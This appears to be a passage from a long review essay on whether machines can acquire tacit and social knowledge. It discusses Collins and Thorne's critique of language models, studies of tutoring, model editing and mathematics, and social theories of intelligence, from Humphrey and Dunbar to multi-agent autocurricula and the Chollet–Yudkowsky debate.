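| The journal's authors mainly cited one another | Yes, but somebody must decide how much is too much |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, a cause long past its sell-by date | Yes, at length |

Collins supplied the first ground from his own understanding of science, and the physicists gave the other seven. Collins and Thorne say that these judgements are almost entirely tacit and that physicists acquire them by talking in small, closed groups. Language models have no access to that talk, partly because they don't take part in the meetings.

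Physicists may well acquire the judgements that way, but most of the facts behind them are on record. Collins and Thorne partly concede this when they say a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. They reply that statistical criteria would rule out every radical new idea. But the physicists' own criteria come close to doing the same, since an unknown outsider with a correct theory would fail at least three of them. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

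The physicists can also make exceptions, an ability that is harder to find in a database. For example, they gave Joseph Weber a hearing when he claimed that an older kind of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne don't report testing whether a model can tell when to make an exception, or even whether it would dismiss the fringe paper, though either test would be easy. They did ask a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model correctly answered no. This shows that models can repeat a settled verdict, but not that they can judge a claim before a verdict has been published.

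Collins and Thorne accept that models might learn from conversation. They expect models to handle fluent speech soon, if they cannot already, and can imagine one joining the gravitational-wave physicists and picking up their ideas, as Collins did over 45 years. Like Collins, it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They think models might one day learn from speech in roughly the order people do, and that sociologists could use such models for socialisation experiments that would be unethical with children. They also warn that feeding models huge amounts of speech, without the boundaries that protect expert groups, would be dangerous because nobody could control what the models learned. These are problems of access and organisation, which engineers and scientists might solve.

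### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also argue that models fail at new problems until people have written about them. Their example comes from the Monty Hall puzzle, in which one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because the host's action does not change the 1/3 probability that the car is in A, so the probability that it is in B is now 2/3.

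In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching doors, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions got this right, but Collins and Thorne doubt that the models had become better at reasoning. They think that people had probably discussed Fraser's puzzle online, or that developers had put in a correction by hand.

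To test this explanation, Collins and Thorne needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about a Monty Hall game played by the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching, and the apocalypse did not affect the answers of those that mentioned it. They then explained the ordinary puzzle to a group of people and asked them the same question. They discarded four of the 14 replies. All ten people whose replies they kept considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Someone who wants a goat has a 2/3 chance of getting one by staying with box A and a 1/3 chance by switching to B. Choosing the open box C, if the host allows it, guarantees a goat, as one person noticed.

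The difference is striking, but the comparison was uneven. The people had just heard the ordinary puzzle explained, so they could guess that the apocalypse had been added for a reason. The models received the question without that explanation. Two of the discarded human replies were simply "yes" and "no", and the "yes" matched the models' advice. That advice is also correct if "the Monty Hall game" means a game whose aim is to win the car. The experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 tended to fall back on a familiar solution, but weaker evidence that people do not.

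Collins and Thorne call this tendency overshadowing and give other examples. In the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's famous thought experiment, a cat in a box may be alive or dead, depending on whether an atom has decayed. When the writer Nikhil Anand told OpenAI's GPT-4o that the cat was dead when it went into the box, the model still gave it a 50% chance of being alive. The network that detected snow instead of wolves had a similar weakness, because it relied on a pattern that usually worked.

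One of Collins's own trials, though it is only one, is hard to reconcile with his and Thorne's conclusion that models fail as soon as a question goes beyond what people have written about. He described a Monty Hall game with ordinary doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne call this success a puzzle, and they do not suggest that anyone had published that version before.

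### Do models improve only because people write more?

Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because it will then be part of the written record. If models do solve it, that would not show that Collins and Thorne are right, since models that had become better at reasoning would solve it too. A fairer test would give new, unpublished puzzles to old and new models. Another test would keep the written record the same and change something else.

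Training on checkable tasks does roughly that. A model attempts the same maths problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, in proportion to how far their score is above the average (0.75), and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to how far theirs is below it (0.25). People supply the problems and final answers, but don't have to write out solutions for the model to copy.

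In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%. The model had learned from the same body of human writing before and after, so new discussions on the internet cannot explain the improvement. Later that year, a group led from Tsinghua University reported a finding that partly supports Collins and Thorne. Models without the extra training could often solve just as many problems if they had enough attempts. The training may therefore have made the model better at using what it had learned from text, without giving it new abilities, though solving a problem nearly every time instead of once in a hundred attempts is still an improvement.

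Collins and Thorne do not deny that better designs, larger models or new kinds of training bring improvements. They claim only that one class of apparent improvements comes mainly from changes in what people have written. That is plausible, and the glass doors may be an example. But they also write that models seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", and DeepSeek's result is strong evidence against that.

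### Original thought

They say language models have reached the level of a PhD student at searching the literature but not at original thought. Mathematics is a good test because mathematicians can often show that an answer is both new and correct.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about undoing a calculation. In one dimension it is easy. The function *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 3 has the same slope everywhere, and (*x* − 3)/2 takes each result back to the original number. In three dimensions, a polynomial map *F* turns three numbers into three others. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant, det *J*, plays the part of the slope, and measures how much *F* stretches or shrinks a small volume. The conjecture, for real or complex numbers, is:

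if det *J* is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes *F*

A single map that satisfies the condition but cannot be undone would refute the conjecture. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports that in July 2026 somebody announced such a map in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable. A short calculation is enough to check it. The paper also reports that systems pairing a neural network with a program that checks its answers now prove open conjectures.

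The models learned a lot of mathematics from people, as every mathematician does. But nobody had written down these answers, so the models must have done more than search the literature. Collins and Thorne accept that computers can contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so completely about methods that progress requires only time and resources, not creativity. Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, but finding one is not routine. The Jacobian conjecture was open for 87 years because nobody knew what to try. If a subject counts as hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, the claim that machines lack original thought cannot be tested.

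Polanyi would have asked how the machines knew what to try. He borrowed a paradox from Plato's *Meno*, which says that someone who knows what they are looking for has no need to search, and someone who does not know would not recognise it. Polanyi concluded that anyone who sees a good problem already has a tacit sense of its solution. Simon replied that a searcher needs only a way to produce candidates and a way to test whether a candidate is a solution.

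DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network that proposes steps with a program called Lean that checks whether each proof is valid. The results of these checks then help to train the network. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues that this moves the tacit part of the search without removing it. There are far too many possible steps to try them all, so the network has to favour some over others, and nobody can state the preferences that its weights contain. That argument seems right. The search does depend on something unstated, as Polanyi said, but a machine can acquire it with the help of a test.

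A proof checker cannot show which theorems are worth proving, and people may learn little from a correct proof. The mathematician Terence Tao observes that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, collaborations and new researchers than human ones. The person who prompted the model may be unable to answer questions about the proof. Tao wrote his own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample as an exercise, because the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle" as first presented. A community may therefore still have work to do before a correct result becomes part of what it knows, though that does not make the result unoriginal.

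### Knowledge inside the weights

In a 2023 essay, *The Smallness of Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Peter Denning argued that there is much more to language, and to people, than these models can master. One way to put the difficulty is that a computer can process only data, and much of what people know how to do never becomes data. This is a serious problem for skills that leave no record. But skilled people often do things that others can record, such as choosing a move in a game or correcting a pupil, and a network might learn something from these records that nobody ever stated. Whether that would count as tacit knowledge depends on what happens inside the network.

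The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test in 1990. He wanted to distinguish tacit knowledge of a rule from two other things. A system has explicit knowledge if it contains a statement of the rule and looks it up, as Cyc did. It merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour happens to fit. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform to a rule about ears and also to one about pupils, and its answers alone may not reveal which, if either, it uses. Tacit knowledge comes in between. The system contains no readable statement of the rule, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Davies set three conditions for this, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* applies to a model that names the cities where landmarks stand:

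- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" do.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several answers depend on the same fact, a single mechanism inside the system must produce them all. A system that had memorised a separate answer to every question about the tower would fail.
- **Syntactic structure.** All inputs about the tower must share some physical property that sets this mechanism going.

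Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" has a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that every occurrence shares. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. Suppose a network represents two questions about the Eiffel Tower as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and one about the Brandenburg Gate as (0.1, 0.9). A mechanism that responds whenever the first number is larger than the second will treat the two Eiffel Tower questions alike. The same principle applies to real networks, which use thousands of numbers. In this small example, the two Eiffel Tower questions do share a property, which is that the first number is larger, so Davies's condition may need less weakening than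 it appears to.

Experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 provide evidence for the second condition. They disrupted a language model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence about a landmark, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the right answer. The results pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed some weights in those layers to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in another city. When that city was Berlin, the model's directions to the tower went past the Brandenburg Gate. Its answers to differently worded questions about the tower mostly changed too, while its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. One mechanism therefore seems to underlie many answers.

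The experiments offer preliminary support for the claim that a model can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. They used an early model, and some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well, so the first step may not show where a fact is stored.

This sense of "tacit" is different from Polanyi's. Anyone who knows where the Eiffel Tower is can put it into words, and so can the model. Only the way the model stores the fact is tacit. Davies's test therefore does not show that a model knows how warmly to greet a neighbour at a funeral, which is the kind of knowledge that matters to Collins.

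Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much stronger claim that the abilities that make language models valuable are the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that if a set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would be an expert system. But expert systems have turned out to be weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

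The argument has two gaps. First, the expert systems people built were weaker, but that does not show that every possible set of rules would be, including sets far longer than anyone could write. Second, even if some abilities cannot be put into rules, some of the valuable ones may still be. MYCIN's readable rules, for example, produced advice about as good as a specialist's.

Cheng also disagrees with Collins about why bodily skill is tacit. In an ancient Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox effortlessly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed a moment ago. Cheng argues that such knowledge is impossible to write down because the quantities vary continuously and affect one another, not just because there are so many. But formulas are good at describing such quantities. One equation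 relates a cyclist's speed, lean and turning circle, which all depend on one another. Carving an ox differs in having many more quantities to relate.

Cheng has better support for the claim that large models can do valuable things that nobody can currently reduce to readable rules. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, call this tacit machine knowledge and point out that it spreads far more easily than human tacit knowledge. A company can copy a trained model without understanding what it has learned, while an apprentice may need years with a master.

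### Learning what experts leave out

If models can pick up unstated knowledge from what people do, they might also be able to put it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths tutoring. The study used real online conversations in which a pupil aged roughly six to eleven makes a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their reasoning in three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy.

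Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own account of how expert teachers think. It wrote one version without examples, one with 320 of the conversations, and one with the conversations and a limit of three steps. To test each account, they had GPT-4o use it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations, and had people with no experience of maths tutoring use it to write their own replies. Each group had between 85 and 99 people after exclusions. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

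| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: improvement over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's account, no examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account, 320 conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's account, 320 conversations, free form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form account based on the conversations did best in both tests. Novices using it scored slightly higher than the experts, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The free-form account beat the account from the interviews by about a quarter of a point when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by about half a point when novices did. Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour contained useful knowledge that the interviews had missed.

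The results support the idea that models can learn from decisions what experts leave out of their explanations, but the paper's title seems too strong. Most of the advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the differences in usefulness between the best account and the one from the interviews were not statistically significant. The best account included advice to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies that novices wrote with its help opened with something like "Good try". An expert could easily have put that advice into words. In Collins's terms, it was relational tacit knowledge, which people could state if someone thought to ask.

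The account from the interviews was also a weak baseline. Its second and third steps list many options, such as "Provide a hint", without advice on which to choose. General teaching tips from two university websites did about as well overall as GPT-4o's best account, although they were less useful for correcting the maths. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies. Their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

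The study also happens to test Collins and Thorne's claim about the written record. Cho and colleagues repeated the work with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model than GPT-4o, and this time the accounts drawn from the conversations were no better than no guidance. GPT-4o's training text ended in September 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku's in August 2023, so nearly the same amount of human writing existed at both dates, yet only GPT-4o could learn much from the tutors. The two companies may have chosen different texts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that differences between the models themselves matter a great deal.

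### What survives of Collins's case

Collins is right that a machine that only reads cannot get some kinds of knowledge. He and Thorne return to the TEA laser for an example. Visitors to a working laser could copy the position of its large capacitor, which kept the top lead short, before anyone had explained in print why the short lead mattered. By the time such a detail is published, researchers will be relying on newer, unpublished ones.

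But this is true of people too. A chemist who has never visited the laboratory does not know where to put the capacitor either, and nobody thinks she lacks general intelligence. To match people, a machine needs to be able to acquire a group's unwritten knowledge when it has the kind of access a person would have, but it does not need to have that knowledge already.

Chatterji and colleagues describe Giuseppe, an AI system that the food company NotCo built to imitate animal products with plants. An early recipe for milk contained dill, and the milk came out green. Giuseppe had a great deal of data about ingredients, but nobody had told it that people expect milk to be white. NotCo's chefs then cooked and tasted its recipes, and their judgements went back into the system, which eventually helped the company find a successful combination that included pineapple and cabbage. The chefs did not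 have to state everything they knew about milk, because their corrections conveyed some of it. Chatterji and colleagues compare this to socialisation, but they do not measure how much of the improvement came from the chefs.

The dispute with Collins is therefore about how much contact a machine needs. At the level of society as a whole, it may not need much. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute typed conversations in which judges had to tell a person from a machine. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes of small talk is an easy test, but Collins himself uses this kind of test for group membership, and the model did well on it without having had a childhood.

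Small groups with unwritten customs are a harder case. Gravitational-wave physicists could question a colleague and a machine three times, first after the machine had read only their publications, then after it had listened to a year of their meetings, and finally after it had spoken at those meetings and they had corrected it. If the machine passed after reading or listening, Collins would be wrong that it has to take part. If it passed only after joining in, he would be right about that, but a machine would also have shown that it could take part.

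## 1976 to 2023: the argument that intelligence comes from social life

Collins argued that a machine has to join a society to learn what its members know. Some biologists and psychologists think social life is the main reason people are so intelligent in the first place. They developed this idea to explain the minds of monkeys and apes, and by 2019 some AI researchers were using it as a guide to building intelligent machines.

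### Crusoe and Man Friday

Nicholas Humphrey, a Cambridge psychologist, noticed that apes seem cleverer than they need to be. In laboratories they solve problems that require reasoning, but he knew of no case of a wild ape using its full reasoning ability to get food or stay safe. He had spent two months watching gorillas in central Africa, and they did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn to do this by trial and error or by copying an experienced animal. Evolution does not usually maintain an ability that drains an animal's resources and is hardly used.

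In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) suggested that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. An ape that wants food, a mate or an ally has to predict what other apes will do while they predict what it will do. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which every move changes the problem. He thought Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived.

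He also thought the process would feed on itself:

1. Animals that outwit other members of their group have more offspring.
2. The offspring inherit some of this ability, so the average member becomes cleverer.
3. It now takes more intelligence to outwit the average member, and the cycle repeats.

He expected the cycle to end when social disputes took up more time than the animals could spare.

Humphrey admitted that much of the evidence was anecdotal. Wolves seemed less intelligent than their complex societies would suggest, and orangutans seemed intelligent despite having simple social lives. He wanted a laboratory test in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to a partner that reacted to it. He suggested that the partner could be a "social robot" controlled by a computer.

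His theory is about why evolution favoured intelligence, so it places few limits on how engineers might produce it. Similarly, engineers can design an aircraft without starting from insulation, even though feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew.

### Brain size and group size

If Humphrey was right, primates that live in larger groups should have more brain to manage them with. Dunbar, in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), compared species using the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is important for reasoning. Group size increased with the relative size of the neocortex, but ecological factors such as diet did not explain neocortex size. If *R* is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain, the line he fitted for the average group size *N* was

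log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ *R*

Doubling *R* therefore multiplies the predicted group size by about ten (2^3.389). For people, *R* is about 4.1, which gives a group of 148. This is "Dunbar's number", usually rounded to 150. *The Social Brain* reports that 150 is also a typical size for communities in small-scale societies and for personal social networks today.

The prediction for people is uncertain, partly because people have a higher *R* than any other primate, so the line has to extend beyond the data. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer data and statistical methods, and one of their 95% intervals ran from 4 people to 520. *Dunbar's Number*, a critique by anthropologists, argues that brain anatomy alone cannot set the limit, because people also keep track of one another through culture, such as systems of kinship terms.

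Other researchers doubt the link between brain size and social life even in monkeys and apes. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues studied more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social measures did. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Dunbar (1998) discussed a rival theory that the mother's spare energy limits the growth of a baby's brain, which would allow larger brains in species with a rich diet. Dunbar also acknowledges, in *The social brain hypothesis and its implications for social evolution*, that the hypothesis takes a very different form in birds and in mammals other than primates.

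Even a reliable correlation between brain size and group size would not show which causes the other. Dunbar thinks the number of neurons limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. If so, large brains make large groups possible, but we would need a further argument to show that living in groups made brains large.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same three to five hours of tests to each of 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests were physical, covering space, quantities and causes, and others were social. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. Children generally copied the method, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube.

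| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tests, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tests, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

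If people were simply more intelligent than apes, the children should have been ahead in both halves of the table. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved a special ability to learn from one another. They argued that children use this ability to absorb what their society knows, which later gives them skills that no ape has, such as mathematics.

The neat contrast depends heavily on two small parts of the test. Learning by watching had only three trials, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tests falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causes depends on a single trial, fetching a reward with a stick, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children succeeded. On the other three tests of causes, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden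 causes in general, including the thoughts that cause other people's behaviour.

Critics also thought the social tests favoured the children. The primatologist Frans de Waal told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, that humans had tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species, which might matter most in social tasks. He and three colleagues published a critical letter in *Science* the following year. Herrmann and colleagues had already addressed this objection, saying that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that the tester's species mattered. The apes were also bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects.

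The study gives moderate support to the view that a human mind needs a social history. Herrmann and colleagues believe that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. But they tested the children one at a time, so they measured an ability of individuals. Living in a society also teaches little to an individual who lacks the ability to learn from it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her with their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word.

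### A group's own intelligence

A stronger version of the social objection holds that intelligence belongs to groups. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues published evidence in *Science* that groups at least differ in a general ability of their own. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well a group would play draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while members' average intelligence predicted this poorly. Groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared the conversation more evenly.

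A statistical factor need not correspond to a single ability. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, relay this criticism of intelligence tests for individuals, and it applies to groups too. Suppose that there are three unrelated skills, A, B and C, which vary equally, and three tasks:

- Task 1 depends on A and B.
- Task 2 depends on B and C.
- Task 3 depends on A and C.

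Each of the three tasks uses two skills, and any two tasks share one skill, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A single factor then accounts for two thirds of the variation, (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, although no skill affects all three tasks.

Later studies disagreed about the results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while taking turns in conversation made no clear difference. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several earlier studies and found little support for a general factor. Woolley and a team led by Christoph Riedl replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found that *c* exists and that the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skills did.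 This is by far the largest dataset, but several of the people who first proposed the factor took part in the analysis, so a large independent replication would be more convincing.

The outcome matters little for AGI because all the members of these groups were people, who had general intelligence before they met. The experiments can show that good teamwork improves a group's results, but not that a single mind could not do the same tasks.

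### Running out of problems

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and two colleagues at DeepMind turned the social theory into a claim about AI. They began with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, where 72 stones enclose the other 289 points. A learner that finds this solution has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

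Leibo and colleagues think that AI research had become stuck training agents alone. Once an agent mastered an artificial world, engineers had to build another. Leibo and colleagues call the shortage of good new tasks the "problem problem". Their solution is an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. Humphrey's apes are one example, since an ape that becomes more cunning gives the rest of the group a harder problem. AlphaZero's training is another. The program played against a copy of itself, so its opponent improved as it did, and the games were never too hard or too easy to learn from.

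Such a sequence can also repeat itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing an opponent that always plays rock will learn to play paper. The opponent then learns scissors, and the learner learns rock, so both are back near where they started. Programmers try to prevent this by having a learner play against many of its earlier versions as well as the newest. Leibo and colleagues suggest that culture does something similar for people by preserving what earlier generations discovered, so that later ones need not keep rediscovering it.

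The one-player game shows that a learner will run out of problems in a small, fixed world. Mathematics has endless theorems, so a single program that proposes statements and checks its own proofs would never run out of problems, though it might have trouble choosing ones worth proving. Software can also generate physical challenges. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues, then mostly at Uber, built POET, which invented obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard. POET trained many walkers and moved promising ones between courses, so it was not a lone learner, but the walkers did not compete or communicate. Interaction between learners is a good source of new problems, but not the only one.

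### Hide-and-seek

In the same year, OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on autocurricula, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, pick up objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

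Each game had 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, each hider received +1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area, but they got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
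|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" into the shelter on top of a box | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

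Each new strategy removed the advantage of the one before it. Once the hiders had a secure shelter, chasing them was useless, so the seekers had a reason to learn about ramps. The researchers expected the sequence to end at phase 4. But a locked ramp still works as a ramp, so the seekers dragged a box to it, climbed up and rode the box across the floor. A quirk in the simulation let an agent move itself and any box it was holding, even when its feet were off the ground.

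Competition also worked better than one kind of curiosity. Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When the reward counted only the positions of boxes, a single agent explored and moved the boxes a great deal. When it counted every detail of the scene, agents moved the boxes much less, presumably because almost any small change then counted as new. Training through hide-and-seek did not require researchers to choose which details to count.

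The agents' skills were narrow, though. The researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, such as remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better on three of these than agents trained from scratch or by curiosity. On a fourth, building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had built shelters in millions of games learned more slowly than agents with no experience, but ended up equally good. Baker and colleagues also thought this small world could probably support no more than six phases.

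The main experiment also did not need several different minds, because one neural network learned both sides of the contest by playing against itself. All the hiders and seekers used the same set of weights, and each acted on what it could see from its own position. Giving each agent separate weights led to the same six phases but took more games.

### Three social sources of new data

By 2023, language models had learned a great deal from human writing, and this changed the argument. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) accept that the most successful AI systems make good use of what humanity has already produced, but ask where new data will come from when that runs out.

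A model can write its own training text, but doing this carelessly makes it worse. Suppose that a phrase appears in one sentence out of every 1,000. If the model writes 500 sentences, there is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that the phrase will be missing from all of them, and a new model trained only on those sentences would never see it. Over several generations, rare material disappears. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose three ways in which interacting agents might produce something fresher:

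- **Collective living.** Agents that share a space compete for the same resources, even if they do not know one another. As a well-known food source becomes crowded, it pays to look for another. Arms races such as hide-and-seek also belong here.
- **Social relationships.** Agents that recognise one another can bargain, form alliances, cheat and detect cheats. They can also copy a successful neighbour, which spreads good ideas but discourages invention if copying is cheaper.
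- **Major transitions.** Sometimes a group becomes so well coordinated that it acts as a larger individual, as when single cells evolved into animals. Language did something similar for people, though they can still leave one group and join another.

They aim for what they call compounding innovation, in which each invention creates the opportunity for the next, as in human technology. They admit that the multi-agent methods of the time "still fail at compounding innovation". Agents usually settled into a fixed pattern or a cycle, and each of the three mechanisms had brought only partial success by itself. The proposal to combine them was therefore a research plan with little direct evidence.

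Their biological examples also suggest that the members of a collective may not be intelligent, because parts tend to become simpler as groups become better coordinated. Cells in tissues can no longer survive alone, and specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Human society may be an exception because people belong to it less completely than ants belong to a colony.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on civilisation

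In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the fear that a machine will design a more intelligent machine, which will design a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and above all a civilisation, and is not a quantity inside a brain that its owner can keep increasing.

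Chollet argued that most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions that others made. A child raised by wolves, like Mowgli in *The Jungle Book*, would not grow up to be a scientist. People with extraordinarily high IQs mostly lead fairly ordinary lives, which suggests that a better brain is soon limited by its surroundings. He concluded that civilisation as a whole slowly improves human abilities, and that no single brain or machine could do this alone.

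Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of learning is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a learner has seen the binary digits 1, 1, 1 and must guess the fourth. If every sequence of four digits is equally likely, the fourth is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no strategy is better than tossing a coin. He took this to mean that intelligence is always specialised for some kind of problem.

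Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superhuman AI, replied the same year. He pointed out that the real world has regularities and is not a random choice from all possible worlds, so a mind that is good at finding those regularities will do well in many places. Human brains work better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments, including ones evolution never prepared them for. They work even on the Moon, because induction from past experience still works there.

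Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about generality. The theorem would count equally against human general intelligence, and nobody needs an AGI to solve problems that have no pattern. Gua is also a problem for Chollet's view, because she lived in a human home and still did not learn to speak. Brains make an enormous difference to intelligence, even if they vary too little among people to show it clearly.

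Chollet is right that a brain without a culture achieves little. But a machine can use the same civilisation that people do. If most human ability is stored in libraries, laboratories and software, a system that can read books and operate equipment does not need to create its own civilisation. How fast such a system could improve itself is a separate question, and experiments and factories might well slow it down.

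### Many programs in one machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that an individual mind is already a society of small mental processes, which he called agents. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he imagined that when a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on an agent called Add, which calls on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. No agent is intelligent by itself, but Minsky believed that enough of them, organised in the right way, would be. If he was right, intelligence requires interaction among many parts, but all of them can be inside one head.

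Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, use the term "collective intelligence" only if the parts have some intelligence or ability to respond of their own, and this matters to the whole. This keeps the idea from applying to everything, since a computer's transistors, for example, do not qualify. They describe Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?" Some of its small agents look for groups of letters and others for rules, such as doubling each letter. When one agent finds something promising, the others become more likely to look for something that fits it, until the program reaches an answer, here ddeeff. But Copycat is a single program, and an ordinary computer runs its agents one at a time.

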